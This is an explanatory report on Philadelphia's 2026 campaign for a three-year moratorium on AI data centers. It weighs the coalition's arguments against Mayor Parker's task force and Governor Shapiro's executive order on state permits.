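# The "No Data Centers in Philly" campaign and its demand for a three-year moratorium

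## The September 2026 rally and its background

On Monday, September 14, 2026, No Data Centers in Philly, a coalition of residents and community groups, rallied outside Philadelphia City Hall to demand a three-year moratorium on new AI data centers. A moratorium is a temporary legal ban on approving or building something, usually while officials write rules for it. The coalition addressed its demand to Mayor Cherelle Parker and to City Council, which would have to pass the ban. City officials report that nobody has proposed a hyperscale data center, the very large kind that companies build for cloud computing and AI, anywhere in Philadelphia. But city planners have identified two pieces of land that could hold one, and the city has no zoning rules for such a building. The coalition wants those rules in place before a developer proposes one.

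*Philly protesters demand city leaders prevent data center development* (2026), a report by the city's public radio station, WHYY, put the crowd at about 100. In late October, DuChene (2026) mentioned a "200-some person protest" in passing in *Data Center Opponents Stage Halloween Protest at City Hall*, for Philadelphia Magazine. WHYY's figure is probably the better one, because the station had a photographer at the rally and published its report that evening. Either figure would be small for a city of about 1.6 million people.

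The organizers scheduled the rally for noon on the south apron of City Hall, according to WHYY's *Protest planned Monday at Philadelphia City Hall for data center moratorium*, and the speakers included neighbors of both possible sites. Sonya Sanders and Shawmar Pitts came from Philly Thrive, a community group that has long campaigned over the former oil refinery in South and Southwest Philadelphia, now the Bellwether District. Senia Lopez lives in the Northeast, where the other site lies. Hannah Sassaman spoke for the People's Tech Project, an advocacy group. In the audience, Donna Greenberg, of Center City, told a reporter for 6abc's *Activists rally at City Hall, demand Philadelphia data center moratorium* (2026) that she feared pollution, noise and surveillance. Mike Benson, of Williamstown, New Jersey, was most concerned about what information data centers could collect, a worry that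 rules on siting, noise or power supply would do little to settle.

### A pause or a ban

The podium displayed "Moratorium now" and the campaign's web address, which reads as a demand for no data centers at all. The campaign combines the two demands. Sanders asked officials to "press pause, write rules that protect us," which describes a temporary pause. Sassaman told 6abc that the coalition wanted a moratorium to make sure that data centers with a list of harmful effects "aren't built," which sounds more like a call to ban at least that kind of data center.

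The petition goes further than the speakers' demand for a three-year moratorium. Supporters who sign *Protect Philly from Predatory Data Centers* on Action Network call on City Council to pledge "No data centers in Philadelphia," and the text mentions neither three years nor a pause. Yet news coverage in the week of the rally described the petition as a request for a pause or a freeze. Kariuki (2026), who described it this way in *What's going on with AI data centers in Philly?*, counted more than 2,600 signatures by the afternoon of September 17. The signatures are good evidence of opposition to data centers, but weaker evidence of support for a three-year stop after which building could resume under new rules.

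The scope of the pause is also undecided. WHYY reported a demand to pause AI data centers, while 6abc reported a demand to halt new data center development in general. On the day of the rally, City Council President Kenyatta Johnson's office told 6abc that Council members and the Parker administration were still discussing the issue and that nobody had introduced legislation or a resolution. Council was due back in session that Thursday.

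Johnson's office was presumably talking about a moratorium, because Council had already addressed data centers. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Planning Commission considers how — and if — data centers should be built* listed two nonbinding resolutions, neither of which restricts what anyone may build. One, from Councilmember Rue Landau, called for hearings on data centers, which Council had not yet held. Councilmember Isaiah Thomas held hearings in late 2025 on rising energy costs and cited data centers as one of the causes.

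### What a data center is, and what makes one hyperscale

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with equipment to power and cool them. Email, streaming, cloud storage and AI chatbots all run on these servers. WHYY's *Data centers explained* describes a typical data center as a high-security structure with few windows that contains servers, the routers and switches that connect them, cooling systems, and backup generators for when the grid fails. In the mid-1940s, the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia housed ENIAC, an early computer that weighed 30 tons, in a 30-by-50-foot room. WHYY counts it as a historical example of a data center.

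That room covered 1,500 square feet. Computing hardware has shrunk greatly since, but demand has grown faster, and AI has changed both the number and the type of chips used. The servers behind email or streaming mostly use central processing units. Companies run AI on graphics processing units instead, because these chips calculate faster, although they also need far more electricity. These changes have led to the very large data centers built in the past few years.

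Sources disagree on how large a data center must be to count as hyperscale. Kariuki sets the minimum at 60,000 square feet. The Planning Commission's July presentation implied a minimum of about 100,000, because it described a 25,000-square-foot building in the city as a quarter the size of the smallest contemporary hyperscale centers. The difference hardly matters for the projects that have alarmed people in the region. Developer Brian O'Neill's plan for Upper Merion Township, in the suburbs northwest of the city, called for five data centers totaling more than 4.6 million square feet, an average of over 900,000 each. But the difference could matter a good deal to anyone drafting a Philadelphia ordinance, because an 80,000-square-foot building would meet Kariuki's minimum but not the commission's.

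Floor area only roughly indicates a data center's demands on its surroundings, and the electricity industry uses megawatts instead. One megawatt, or one million watts, can run a thousand 1,000-watt space heaters at once. Megawatts measure how fast a building uses electricity at a given moment, whereas a household bill counts the energy used over a month. An operating data center consumes as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, according to WHYY. In August, the planning board in nearby Vineland, in southern New Jersey, approved the second phase of a 300-megawatt data center (WHYY, *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*, 2026).

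WHYY's household comparison cannot hold for every data center. WHYY's *Philadelphia residents say they need a moratorium, not a task force* (2026) describes the city's existing data centers as small and says they use minimal resources. The Planning Commission counted eight, all from a time when such buildings attracted little controversy. One operates at 3701 Market Street in University City. Another, at 4775 League Island Boulevard in the Navy Yard, a former naval base in South Philadelphia, is the 25,000-square-foot building in the commission's comparison. It would not be hyperscale by either definition, and the Upper Merion plan has about 180 times its floor area.

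Other counts are higher. Maps cited in WHYY's explainer show dozens of data centers "locally," but that area extends beyond the city, and a data center can be as small as a closet. The exact number matters little to the argument over a moratorium. Philadelphia has had small data centers for years but never a hyperscale one, so neither side can point to a local example of its effects.

### Who has a say

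City Council, Philadelphia's legislature, makes the city's zoning law, so the moratorium the coalition wants would start there. The mayor runs the city's departments and can direct them by executive order, as Parker did two days after the rally when she set up a task force to study data centers. The City Planning Commission studies land use and advises on zoning. It can recommend a new rule for data centers but cannot enact one.

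Three other organizations are important here, and the city government controls none of them. PECO, a subsidiary of the energy company Exelon, is the electric utility for Philadelphia and its suburbs and would have to connect any large data center to the grid. PJM Interconnection, a nonprofit based in Montgomery County, operates the regional grid and electricity market that include Pennsylvania. It has named the growth of data centers as one reason for strain on that grid. The developer HRP Group, formerly Hilco Redevelopment Partners, bought the 1,300-acre refinery and is turning it into what PhillyCAM, the city's community media station, describes as an industrial and innovation campus. The petition opens with the complaint that developers will neither confirm nor deny plans for a data center there.

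### How the demand reached City Hall

Pileggi (2026), in *Philadelphia residents launch 'No Data Centers in Philly' campaign*, reported the September rally for FOX 29 as the campaign's launch, but people had been asking for a moratorium in Philadelphia for months, and elsewhere in the state for longer. The three-year term matches a state bill, SB1359, which would pause data center development across Pennsylvania. Senator Katie Muth, a Democrat from Chester County, filed it in May. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch organized a rally for the bill in the Capitol Rotunda in Harrisburg on June 23. The group's count appears in the headline of its *180+ Impacted Residents Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026), though the text refers to hundreds. Much of the anger at the rally was directed at Governor Josh Shapiro. Altoona Mirror's *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium*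 (2026) reported that speakers accused him of siding with wealthy technology companies.

The issue reached Philadelphia on July 16, when Planning Commission staff gave an informational presentation on data centers. There was no application to consider, but city planner Amy Boyd told the commissioners that her colleagues wanted to be ready for "when the topic becomes more pressing in our city." She covered jobs, energy use, health effects and the zoning code, which has no category for data centers. Staff suggested that a new law might create one. They also identified the Bellwether District and city-owned land at 2600 Grant Avenue, by Northeast Philadelphia Airport, as the only two sites in the city large enough for the biggest kind of data center.

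The planners meant this as an inventory of land, but members of the public took it as something closer to a shortlist. Octavia Howell, the commission's director, said the city was not considering the Grant Avenue site and that no one had asked it to. More than a dozen community groups and other activists objected, several times calling for a moratorium like the one New York State had recently adopted. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that nobody spoke in favor of data centers during the public comment period. Their concern about the list was understandable, given what was happening a few miles away.

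*Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* describes several suburban projects: a 250-acre Amazon complex under construction in Bucks County, proposals in Upper Merion and Plymouth townships, and a planned data center in East Whiteland Township on a Superfund site (land on the federal list for toxic cleanup). The handling of the East Whiteland project helped prompt a ballot question on adding two members to the township's board. Upper Merion's supervisors unanimously rejected O'Neill's plan in August, and he sued the township in September. Residents celebrated when he withdrew a zoning appeal in October, but his attorney, Marc Kaplin, said that he was only changing tactics and would continue the lawsuits (DuChene, 2026). These fights show the Philadelphia coalition that residents can stop a plan, at least temporarily, and that a developer may go to court to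 revive it.

National opinion was moving the same way. In a June to July survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Policy Center, 61% of US adults opposed the construction of new data centers near them, up from its February and March survey, according to Kariuki. The survey does not measure opinion in Philadelphia, but it makes it less likely that the mood at the July meeting was peculiar to people who attend planning meetings.

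### Timeline

- Before the rally, exact date unknown: Supporters begin signing a petition that asks City Council to pledge "No data centers in Philadelphia."
- May 2026: State Senator Katie Muth files SB1359, a bill for a three-year statewide moratorium.
- June 23, 2026: Supporters of Muth's bill rally at the State Capitol in Harrisburg.
- July 16, 2026: Planning Commission staff present their research on data centers and name two possible sites in the city.
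- August 2026: Governor Shapiro signs an executive order that tightens the state's terms for data centers without pausing them.
- August 2026: Upper Merion's Board of Supervisors rejects O'Neill's data center plan.
- August 31, 2026: Perrin (2026), in *Will a Data Center Join the Philadelphia Bellwether District's Mix of Manufacturers*, reports strong opposition to a data center among planners and neighborhood leaders.
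- September 14, 2026: No Data Centers in Philly rallies at City Hall for a three-year moratorium.
- September 16, 2026: Mayor Parker creates the Data Center Task Force, with ten members and a deadline of June 30, 2027, as PhillyVoice's *Task force to evaluate potential impacts of data centers in Philly* (2026) reports.
- September 17, 2026: The petition stands at more than 2,600 signatures, and campaigners say that a task force is no substitute for a moratorium.
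- September 2026: O'Neill sues Upper Merion Township to force approval of his plan.
- October 19, 2026: News spreads that O'Neill has withdrawn his zoning appeal; his lawsuits continue.
- Last week of October 2026: Coalition members in Halloween costumes, among them a pumpkin and a Rosie the Riveter, hand out flyers at City Hall and lobby Council members for a moratorium, with still no plans for a data center on either site.

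## The case for a three-year pause

The coalition mainly argues that City Council should stop construction of large data centers first and write rules for them afterwards. Philadelphia has no such rules, and writing them will probably take at least a year. If a developer files plans during that time, the new rules may not apply to the project. This argument works even if no developer has a project ready.

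### Why the pause would have to come first

The day before the rally, WHYY quoted a press release in which Shawmar Pitts, managing co-director of Philly Thrive, called the absence of rules "a recipe for disaster." At the rally, Hannah Sassaman, executive director of the People's Tech Project, told 6abc that a developer "could break ground today" unless Council passed a citywide moratorium.

That is implausible if taken literally, because a hyperscale data center needs designs, building permits and a very large power connection. But Sassaman has a point about zoning. According to Perrin, the industrial zoning of the Bellwether District allows "intensive, high-impact uses," and the Planning Commission said a far smaller data center in north Center City has the same zoning. A developer could cite both facts to argue that the code already permits a data center at the old refinery.

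The coalition's best evidence that rules can come too late is from the suburbs. In Upper Merion and other municipalities, DuChene reported, residents campaigned for ordinances that strictly limited where and how developers could build, then found that the ordinances did not cover projects whose developers had already filed applications. Upper Merion's supervisors rejected Brian O'Neill's plan anyway, though the township now has to defend that decision in court. The comparison with Philadelphia is also imperfect because the state law that governs zoning in Upper Merion does not apply in the city, so an early filing may not protect a developer there in the same way.

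Mayor Parker's task force has until June 30, 2027, to report. Alex Bomstein, executive director of the Clean Air Council, a Philadelphia environmental group, told WHYY that on this schedule nobody would introduce regulations until the fall of 2027. Council would then need more time to pass them. Without a moratorium, he said, "we will be waiting while the development will be happening." Parker's own announcement supports his argument, because she said the city needed to understand the facts and identify safeguards "before Philadelphia considers any major data center proposal." A moratorium could make developers wait for that work, which the task force cannot do by writing recommendations.

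The lack of a proposal makes a pause look less necessary, but it also means that no developer would lose a Philadelphia project. If Council waits until a company has spent money on land and engineering, a moratorium will look like an attack on that company, and the company will have more reason to sue. O'Neill's lawsuits suggest this is a realistic worry.

### What the coalition wants Council to pass

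The speakers agreed on three years but left most of the other terms open. Pitts asked Council to pause "data center construction" and gave no minimum size. Taken literally, his wording would also stop new data centers as small as those that have operated in Philadelphia for years. Supporters of the state bill, SB1359, describe a narrower pause. PSR Pennsylvania, the state chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility, says the bill would cover new hyperscale data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. lawmakers must pass a full moratorium on hyperscale data centers* (2026), an opinion piece, has the same limit in its title. The Philadelphia coalition could probably adopt this limit without giving up much, since its members object mainly to very large buildings.

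The safeguards are also general so far. Pitts wants guidelines that protect "our health, affordability, and quality of life." Sonya Sanders, the board president of Philly Thrive, told WHYY that the city should also set up a process "that makes sure Philadelphians decide what is built in our neighborhoods." Reporters quoted no one at the rally who proposed a noise limit in decibels, a cap on water use or a minimum distance from homes. The coalition can fairly answer that the purpose of the pause is to work out such numbers, but the moratorium would end after three years whether or not Council had finished the rules.

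The speakers quoted in news coverage did not explain why the pause should last three years. PSR Pennsylvania says the state pause, which is equally long, would force decision-makers to do proper research into the effects of data centers. The city's timetable offers another rough justification. A three-year moratorium passed at the end of 2026 would last until the end of 2029. A one-year pause would expire about when Bomstein expects the first regulations to reach Council. A two-year pause would leave Council roughly a year to debate and pass them, which might be enough, so the third year looks like a margin for delay.

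### The groups and what they bring

Philly Thrive and the People's Tech Project were working together well before the rally. On June 21, PhillyCAM broadcast Schaffer's report on a workshop the two groups had held about data centers. Participants chose a subject such as energy costs, air pollution or surveillance and practiced telling a story about how it had affected their lives. One said that she could afford to send her child to daycare only one day a week and could not imagine prices rising further. The broadcast came more than three weeks before the Planning Commission named the two possible sites, so the campaign did not begin as a reaction to the commission's list.

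Philly Thrive, based in Grays Ferry, brings residents who live beside the old refinery into the campaign. The People's Tech Project contributes arguments about the technology industry and sponsored an online orientation for new campaigners on September 29. Its director, Sassaman, has connected the Philadelphia campaign with resistance in the rest of the state. In *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics*, a Tech Policy Press interview (Hendrix, 2026), she described opposition in Pittsburgh, Erie, Harrisburg and rural counties, and said that what data centers offer these places "isn't much."

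The Clean Air Council adds expertise on pollution and an argument about climate. In a November 2025 statement published by PA Environment Daily (2025), Bomstein said that data centers worldwide would emit 2.5 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2030, and compared this to adding 116 million gasoline cars to the road. The two figures match only if 2.5 billion tons is a total over about five years, because a typical American car emits between four and five tons a year. Climate is a weaker reason for a city moratorium than for a national one, because global emissions may hardly change if a developer builds in Bucks County instead of Philadelphia.

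Make the Road PA, which organizes Latino and immigrant communities, took some of the photographs DuChene published of the October protest. PSR Pennsylvania is another ally. Its environment and health education director, Linnea Bond, told the Planning Commission in July that rising electricity costs were "a huge health issue" as well as an affordability issue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

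### Grays Ferry's experience with the refinery

Pitts was born and raised in Grays Ferry. He told Schaffer that the refinery's flame burned constantly, and that when his mother developed breast cancer he asked his father why everybody kept getting sick. Schaffer reported that Drexel University researchers had found disproportionate rates of asthma, cancer and heart disease among people living near the site. Residents who lived with that illness would understandably want to know the health effects of the next large facility before anyone builds it, even though the rates do not establish how much of the illness the refinery caused.

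The refinery had operated for about 150 years when an explosion and fire in 2019 closed it and pushed its owner into bankruptcy. Neighbors had little influence over what came next. In 2024, Council voted unanimously to extend potential tax breaks for companies on the site by ten years. Philly Thrive members, who wanted stronger guarantees for residents first, came to the meeting dressed as clowns to mock the council members (WHYY, *Philadelphia City Council approves extension of tax breaks for former PES refinery*).

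A week after the vote, HRP Group, the site's owner, announced a $10 million community benefits commitment negotiated with grassroots groups. Philly Thrive refused to sign. Pitts told Perrin that his group had wanted a more thorough cleanup and a prohibition on harmful construction. "They just wanted to step right over us," he said. A moratorium would legally require, for three years, part of what Philly Thrive could not get HRP to accept.

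This history also explains why Pitts won't wait for a proposal. "I've been around long enough to see what's happening without the smoking gun," he told Perrin. His experience is a good reason to want binding rules instead of assurances, but it is not evidence that HRP has chosen to build a data center.

Philly Thrive has alternatives in mind for the land. Its goals include union jobs that can support a family, with training and hiring in Grays Ferry and nearby neighborhoods, and a central role for residents in planning. Sassaman told 6abc that people in Grays Ferry want grocery stores and closer libraries. HRP is cleaning the site only to a nonresidential standard, so the realistic alternatives to a data center are other businesses, not houses or parks. The number of permanent jobs per acre therefore matters a great deal to Philly Thrive.

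### What is different about the Northeast

News reports named Senia Lopez, the rally speaker from the Northeast, but did not quote her. The clearest objection to the site came at the Planning Commission's July meeting, where members of the public opposed using city-owned land for a data center. This complaint differs from the one in Grays Ferry because it concerns what the city does with its own property.

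City ownership of the land also weakens the case for urgency, because the city can refuse to sell or lease it with or without a moratorium. A moratorium would mainly protect Northeast residents if city officials changed their minds.

The campaign appears to be more established in other neighborhoods. The sign-up form for the September orientation, No Data Centers in Philly's *City Wide Town Hall*, asked people whether they lived in Grays Ferry or in Port Richmond, a neighborhood on the Delaware River several miles from the Grant Avenue site. It did not ask whether they lived near the airport.

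### The harms the coalition cites

Sassaman gave the most specific figures, telling 6abc that data centers can "kick your electricity bills up hundreds, if not thousands of dollars," but she didn't say over what period. Pitts told Schaffer that bills could rise because a data center requires new equipment on the electric grid, and the cost of that equipment "falls on us."

Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, had made a similar argument to a City Council committee in October 2025. Finn's written testimony, *Public Policymaking on AI* (2025), cited a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that Pennsylvania households paid $491.7 million in 2024 for transmission costs caused by data centers. That averages a little under $100 for each of the state's roughly five million households, which is well short of thousands, though it covers only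 one part of the bill.

Finn and Sassaman also pointed to a $10 million relief fund that PECO set up in 2025 for customers with overdue bills. The fund is evidence that many people were struggling to pay, but it does not show that data centers were the reason.

Sassaman told Hendrix that data centers in Virginia and Maryland had already affected electricity rates in Pennsylvania, because the states share a regional grid. If so, this also weakens the argument from electricity bills, since a moratorium in Philadelphia would leave those costs in place and could prevent only what a data center in the city would add.

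Sassaman also said that a data center could raise a neighborhood's temperature "by 5 or 15 degrees," make a hum "that never ceases" and produce a "terrible amount" of pollution from natural gas. The temperature range is wide, and 6abc's report gave no source for it. Air pollution would depend heavily on whether a data center burned gas to make its own power or ran generators only as a backup. O'Neill's rejected plan for Upper Merion included gas turbines and diesel backup generators, which is one reason people in the region associate data centers with smoke.

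Campaigners have used very different numbers for water. People who sign the Action Network petition endorse the claim that data centers drain "hundreds of thousands of gallons" a day, while organizers at the June workshop said a large one can use up to five million gallons a day. Both could be true, since the workshop figure was a maximum, but a city engineer would want to know which figure to plan for.

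The coalition can cite the city's own planners to argue that data centers create few jobs. Commission staff found that data centers employ one worker per 5,000 square feet, about 13% of what a warehouse of similar size would employ. At that rate, a data center of one million square feet would have 200 permanent workers. One commissioner suspected that the estimate left out some maintenance work. Even so, the argument about jobs is probably the coalition's best-supported claim, and it bears directly on what Grays Ferry residents want from the refinery land. The petition also includes a complaint about government tax breaks for companies that build data centers. That complaint is especially strong at the Bellwether District, where Council has already extended the potential tax breaks.

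### The surveillance objection

Some of the coalition's members object to how the servers would be used as well as to the buildings themselves. Pitts said in the press release that the industry "powers surveillance." The petition accuses billionaires of using AI to take people's data, to "surveil Black and brown communities" and to displace workers. The orientation form asked people for their three main reasons for opposing data centers, and the options included technology's role in surveillance and incarceration, job loss, and the industry's power over elected officials. Other opponents in the city have broader worries about AI. In *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, Sharmin Hossain, of West Philadelphia, told WHYY that she and her friends were scared of the way companies were pushing AI into all of their devices.

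Finn gave the fullest version of this argument in testimony, describing AI as a supply chain in which every application depends on chips, software, data, human labor and data centers. On this view, people who object to how police, landlords or employers use AI have reason to oppose data centers. Finn gave the example of automated license plate readers, which federal immigration officers have used to target immigrant communities. That would give a group such as Make the Road PA a direct interest in the campaign.

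Keeping servers out of Philadelphia would not keep surveillance out, because the city's police can use software that runs on servers in Virginia. Zoning rules would not help either, but Council has more direct tools. Finn urged it to restrict the use of algorithms in policing, housing and public benefits, and noted that it had passed a law in 2024 against landlords' use of the RealPage algorithm to set rents. The coalition could still argue that a local refusal adds to national pressure on the industry, but that argument supports keeping data centers out altogether rather than pausing to write rules.

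### Whether the pause is a step toward a ban

Some of the campaign's supporters clearly want more than a three-year pause. The petition's 2,600 signers endorsed a pledge of no data centers at all. The September orientation's organizers invited people to discuss "this data center in Philly" and how to "stop it," as though a project already existed. Schaffer reported that Philly Thrive wants its part of South Philadelphia to stay free of data centers. When Parker announced her task force, some of its critics on Instagram called for an outright ban.

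Other campaigns have combined the two aims openly. The AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, a toolkit, encourages organizers to identify the strongest policy they could want and offers lesser protections for places where that policy is not feasible. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) uses "moratorium" and "pause" interchangeably to describe a national campaign that more than 230 organizations have supported. These documents make it easier to see how a group could sincerely ask for a pause while hoping for more, though they don't show what the Philadelphia coalition has privately agreed.

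Sanders's demand for a process in which residents decide what gets built could unite people who want a ban with people who want safeguards. If the new rules gave neighborhoods real power over large projects, those who want a ban could refuse every project, while those who want safeguards could accept one that met them. But officials cannot tell in advance which group they are bargaining with, so a council member who offers strict limits on noise, water and electricity use has no assurance that the coalition would accept a data center that complied.

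The coalition has continued to press publicly for the pause. At their Halloween protest, members lobbied Council and warned passersby about financial, environmental, health and surveillance risks. One sign read "Data Centers Are Scary." DuChene said they wanted a moratorium long enough for the city to study the effects before agreeing to any construction. That would still let the city approve construction eventually, which the petition's pledge would not.

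## The case for writing rules without a pause

Mayor Parker and Governor Shapiro have each responded to the opposition with an executive order that doesn't stop anyone from building a data center. Parker ordered a study that should lead to city rules. Shapiro told state agencies to slow down developers of large data centers who refuse the state's conditions. Both officials accept that data centers can do harm, but they think government can limit that harm without a ban.

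Writing rules without a pause looks like a reasonable bet in a city where nobody has proposed a hyperscale data center. Rules on noise, water or electricity costs could block a bad project and allow a tolerable one, whereas a moratorium would stop both. But the rules would have to be in place before a developer applies.

### The mayor's task force

Parker signed Executive Order 2026-06 on September 16, two days after the rally. It gave the Data Center Task Force ten members, all from city government. PhillyVoice reported that the Office of Sustainability and the Office of Clean and Green lead the group, which includes representatives from at least eight other departments. Parker chose these two environmental offices rather than the Department of Commerce, whose job includes attracting employers. Her choice suggests she wants the group to take the possible harms seriously, or at least wants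 residents to think so.

The task force must research how data centers could help or hurt residents, study best practices for "responsible development," and consult experts and community groups. *Philadelphia launches data center task force amid concerns over energy and environment* (Scrivens, 2026) lists the subjects as energy, water, health, safety, environment, jobs and city costs. These cover most of the coalition's complaints, but not surveillance.

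By June 30, 2027, the task force must recommend where data centers could go, how developers should place the buildings on a site and how large the buildings could be. Its report must also cover environmental effects, safety, the city's finances, possible regulations and decommissioning, which means closing a data center and removing its equipment. Decommissioning matters to people in Grays Ferry, who have already watched one large industrial owner go bankrupt and leave a cleanup to the next owner.

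Asking where data centers should go and how large they should be implies that some might be acceptable. Still, the task force could recommend a size limit low enough to keep out every hyperscale project. If Council made that limit permanent, it would give many people in the coalition more than a three-year moratorium could.

They have less reason to like the task force's membership. Community groups can give it evidence, but its seats belong to city departments. Parker promised residents "a meaningful voice from the start," but the city would still make the decision. Sonya Sanders had asked for residents to make it.

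### Whether the city's rules can arrive in time

Parker said on social media that the task force would help make sure the city was prepared and "our neighborhoods are protected." The statement WHYY quoted contains no argument against a moratorium, and Council could pass one while the task force worked. The disagreement between Parker and the coalition is therefore about what developers may do in the meantime.

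City Council's calendar supports the Clean Air Council's prediction that nobody would introduce regulations before the fall of 2027. In 2026, City Council was due back from its summer break on September 17. If it keeps a similar schedule in 2027, a report delivered on June 30 will reach members during the break.

The election makes the timetable worse. Philadelphians will choose a mayor and all 17 Council members in November 2027, and the winners will take office in January. A bill introduced in September would have less than four months before a new Council took over. The party primaries, which usually decide Philadelphia's elections, are in May, so most races will probably be decided before voters can read the task force's recommendations.

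Parker's announcement did not address this problem directly. Her best reply would be that June 30 is a deadline, and the task force could build on the Planning Commission's July research and send Council a draft before then. No developer has a project before the city, so a few months' delay may do no harm.

Parker could also argue that her promise not to consider a major proposal until the city has safeguards already gives residents something like an informal pause. She can keep that promise on the city's own land at Grant Avenue, but the Bellwether District belongs to HRP Group. If the zoning there already allows a data center, the city may have little to consider beyond a routine permit, and an announcement on Instagram would not give officials a legal reason to refuse the permit.

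### City Council's record

Council could have started work on rules or a pause without the mayor. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that there had been talk of a moratorium in Council earlier in 2026, but members had passed only the two nonbinding resolutions.

By mid-July, Council had not held the hearings that Councilmember Rue Landau's resolution called for. They would be useful whichever side is right, because members could ask PECO what it has planned for the two possible sites and HRP what it intends to do with its land, and both companies would have to answer or decline in public. Councilmember Isaiah Thomas's 2025 hearings on energy costs could not settle where a data center may be built or how loud it may be.

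Parker created the task force two days after Council President Kenyatta Johnson's office told 6abc about its discussions with her administration, so the task force plausibly came out of those discussions. It also gives any council member who would rather not vote on a moratorium a respectable reason to wait until summer. Johnson's view carries extra weight because his district includes the old refinery, and council members by custom defer to the district's representative on land use.

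No bill for a moratorium or for a data center zoning category appears to have reached Council since September. DuChene reported in late October that coalition members were still lobbying for a moratorium bill. By early December, almost five months had passed since the planners suggested a zoning category. The delay is awkward for anyone who prefers rules to a pause, because a council member who opposes the moratorium so far has no ordinance to offer instead.

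A quick interim rule might address some of both sides' concerns. Council could require a public hearing and special approval for any data center above a certain size, and wait for the task force's report before setting limits on noise, water and power. Developers could still apply to build these data centers, but a routine permit would not be enough. The coalition has not asked for this rule, and it would protect residents less than a moratorium because a board could approve a project that neighbors opposed.

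### Shapiro's change of course

The governor has moved further and faster than the city, partly because he was friendlier to data centers from the start. In 2025 he welcomed a $20 billion investment by Amazon in AI campuses (PhillyVoice, 2026). His administration also admitted data centers to the PA Permit Fast Track Program, which he had created in 2024 to speed up state permits for favored projects.

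On February 3, 2026, he announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development Requirements, or GRID, and on May 27 his administration published the standards. They cover energy affordability, transparency and community engagement, workforce and economic development, and environmental protection. The standards did not satisfy opponents, who rallied in Harrisburg less than four weeks later.

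Shapiro had wanted legislators to enact the standards. When the effort stalled in a divided General Assembly, he bypassed it by signing Executive Order 2026-05 on August 18, according to Axios Philadelphia (2026). At his news conference, he called his new rules the "strictest guardrails in the nation," complained of an "unacceptable number of speculative proposals," and referred to the opposition in Montgomery County, where Upper Merion and Plymouth are.

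Axios Philadelphia described Shapiro as a potential 2028 presidential contender and put his change of position in the context of growing public opposition. If that reading is right, the coalition can take some encouragement, because pressure evidently moved a governor who had courted the industry. It also has reason not to rely too heavily on the order, because Shapiro could change his position again, and he or a later governor can rescind the order at any time.

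The order drew praise from people who had wanted more local control. *What People Are Saying About Governor Shapiro's Executive Order* (2026), published by the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, includes an endorsement from Dave Sanko, who runs the state association of township supervisors. He said that eight governors had talked about cooperating with local governments and that this one was "walking the walk." Jay Costa, the Senate's Democratic leader, used the occasion to accuse Senate Republicans of abandoning ratepayers. Sanko's support is more informative, because townships have fought many data center projects and his members will have to work with the order.

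### How the state order works

Most of the order concerns permits from Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP). A large data center may need several, such as permits for its effects on air or water. Shapiro cannot rewrite the laws behind those permits by himself, but he can tell DEP how to handle applications, and he has used that power to reward developers who accept the GRID Requirements.

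The main provisions of the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) apply to data centers with a peak demand of more than 25 megawatts. The 300-megawatt project in Vineland, New Jersey, would be twelve times that threshold. Philadelphia could also set a power threshold in an ordinance, which would avoid the disagreement over how much floor area makes a data center hyperscale. But any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and the order does not define how DEP should count a campus built in stages of, say, 20 megawatts each.

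A developer above the threshold who accepts the state's terms goes through these steps:

1. The developer describes the project to DEP and gives notice that it intends to comply with GRID.
2. The developer meets with DEP, lists the permits it will seek and says when it expects local approval, or when it received it.
3. Before submitting any new application, the developer signs a Consent Order and Agreement for the project. This is a binding contract of a type that DEP more often uses to settle pollution violations.
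4. DEP notifies the local government and the state Department of Revenue that the developer has signed.
5. DEP reviews each application as it comes in, even if the local government has not decided yet.
6. Once the developer shows that it has every local zoning and land development approval, and that the project fits the local comprehensive plan, DEP can issue permits. It writes the GRID terms into them as conditions, as far as the law allows.

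A developer can refuse to sign and still get permits, but more slowly.

| | Developer signs | Developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| When DEP starts its review | When applications arrive | After all local approvals, and after any authorization the project needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater |
| When DEP issues permits | One by one, after local approvals | Only after DEP has received and reviewed every application |
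| State programs that guarantee decision times or refund fees | Apply, with the clock starting after local approvals | Do not apply |
| Fast Track program | Closed | Closed |

The governor's publicity makes the order sound stricter than this. In *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026), the Pennsylvania Governor's Office said DEP would "only review permit applications" from developers who had made a legally binding commitment to GRID and received local approval. But the order contains detailed instructions for reviewing applications from developers who have made no such commitment. In *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, Bockis, Dixon and Witmer (2026) likewise tell their law firm's clients that a developer needs either a consent order or all its local approvals before DEP will review its application.

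A developer who refuses to sign therefore faces mostly delay, and how long depends on the local government. If a township takes a year over hearings, the developer loses a year in which DEP could have been reviewing its applications. If a city's zoning already allows the building and officials approve it within weeks, the developer loses only those weeks, plus the inconvenience of receiving all its permits at the end. The order could put less pressure on a developer in Philadelphia than on one in Upper Merion, depending on how the city's code treats data centers.

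Tax savings may be a stronger incentive than speed. Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data centers from sales and use tax on computer equipment, and Shapiro directed the Department of Revenue to make sure new applicants for the exemption comply with GRID. The state sales tax is 6%, so the exemption saves a company $60 million on every $1 billion it spends on otherwise taxable servers. AI companies replace their chips often, so they would save repeatedly. However, the legislature created the exemption by statute, which the governor's order cannot override. A company that met the statute's terms could argue in court that the governor had no power to add requirements.

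### What GRID would ask of a developer

Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, warned that the order "could materially reshape" how companies develop and run data centers in Pennsylvania. Developers may face new requirements on power supply, grid upgrades, environmental controls and their workforce. They may also have to offer community benefit agreements covering noise, lighting, traffic, air quality, emergency response and financial contributions.

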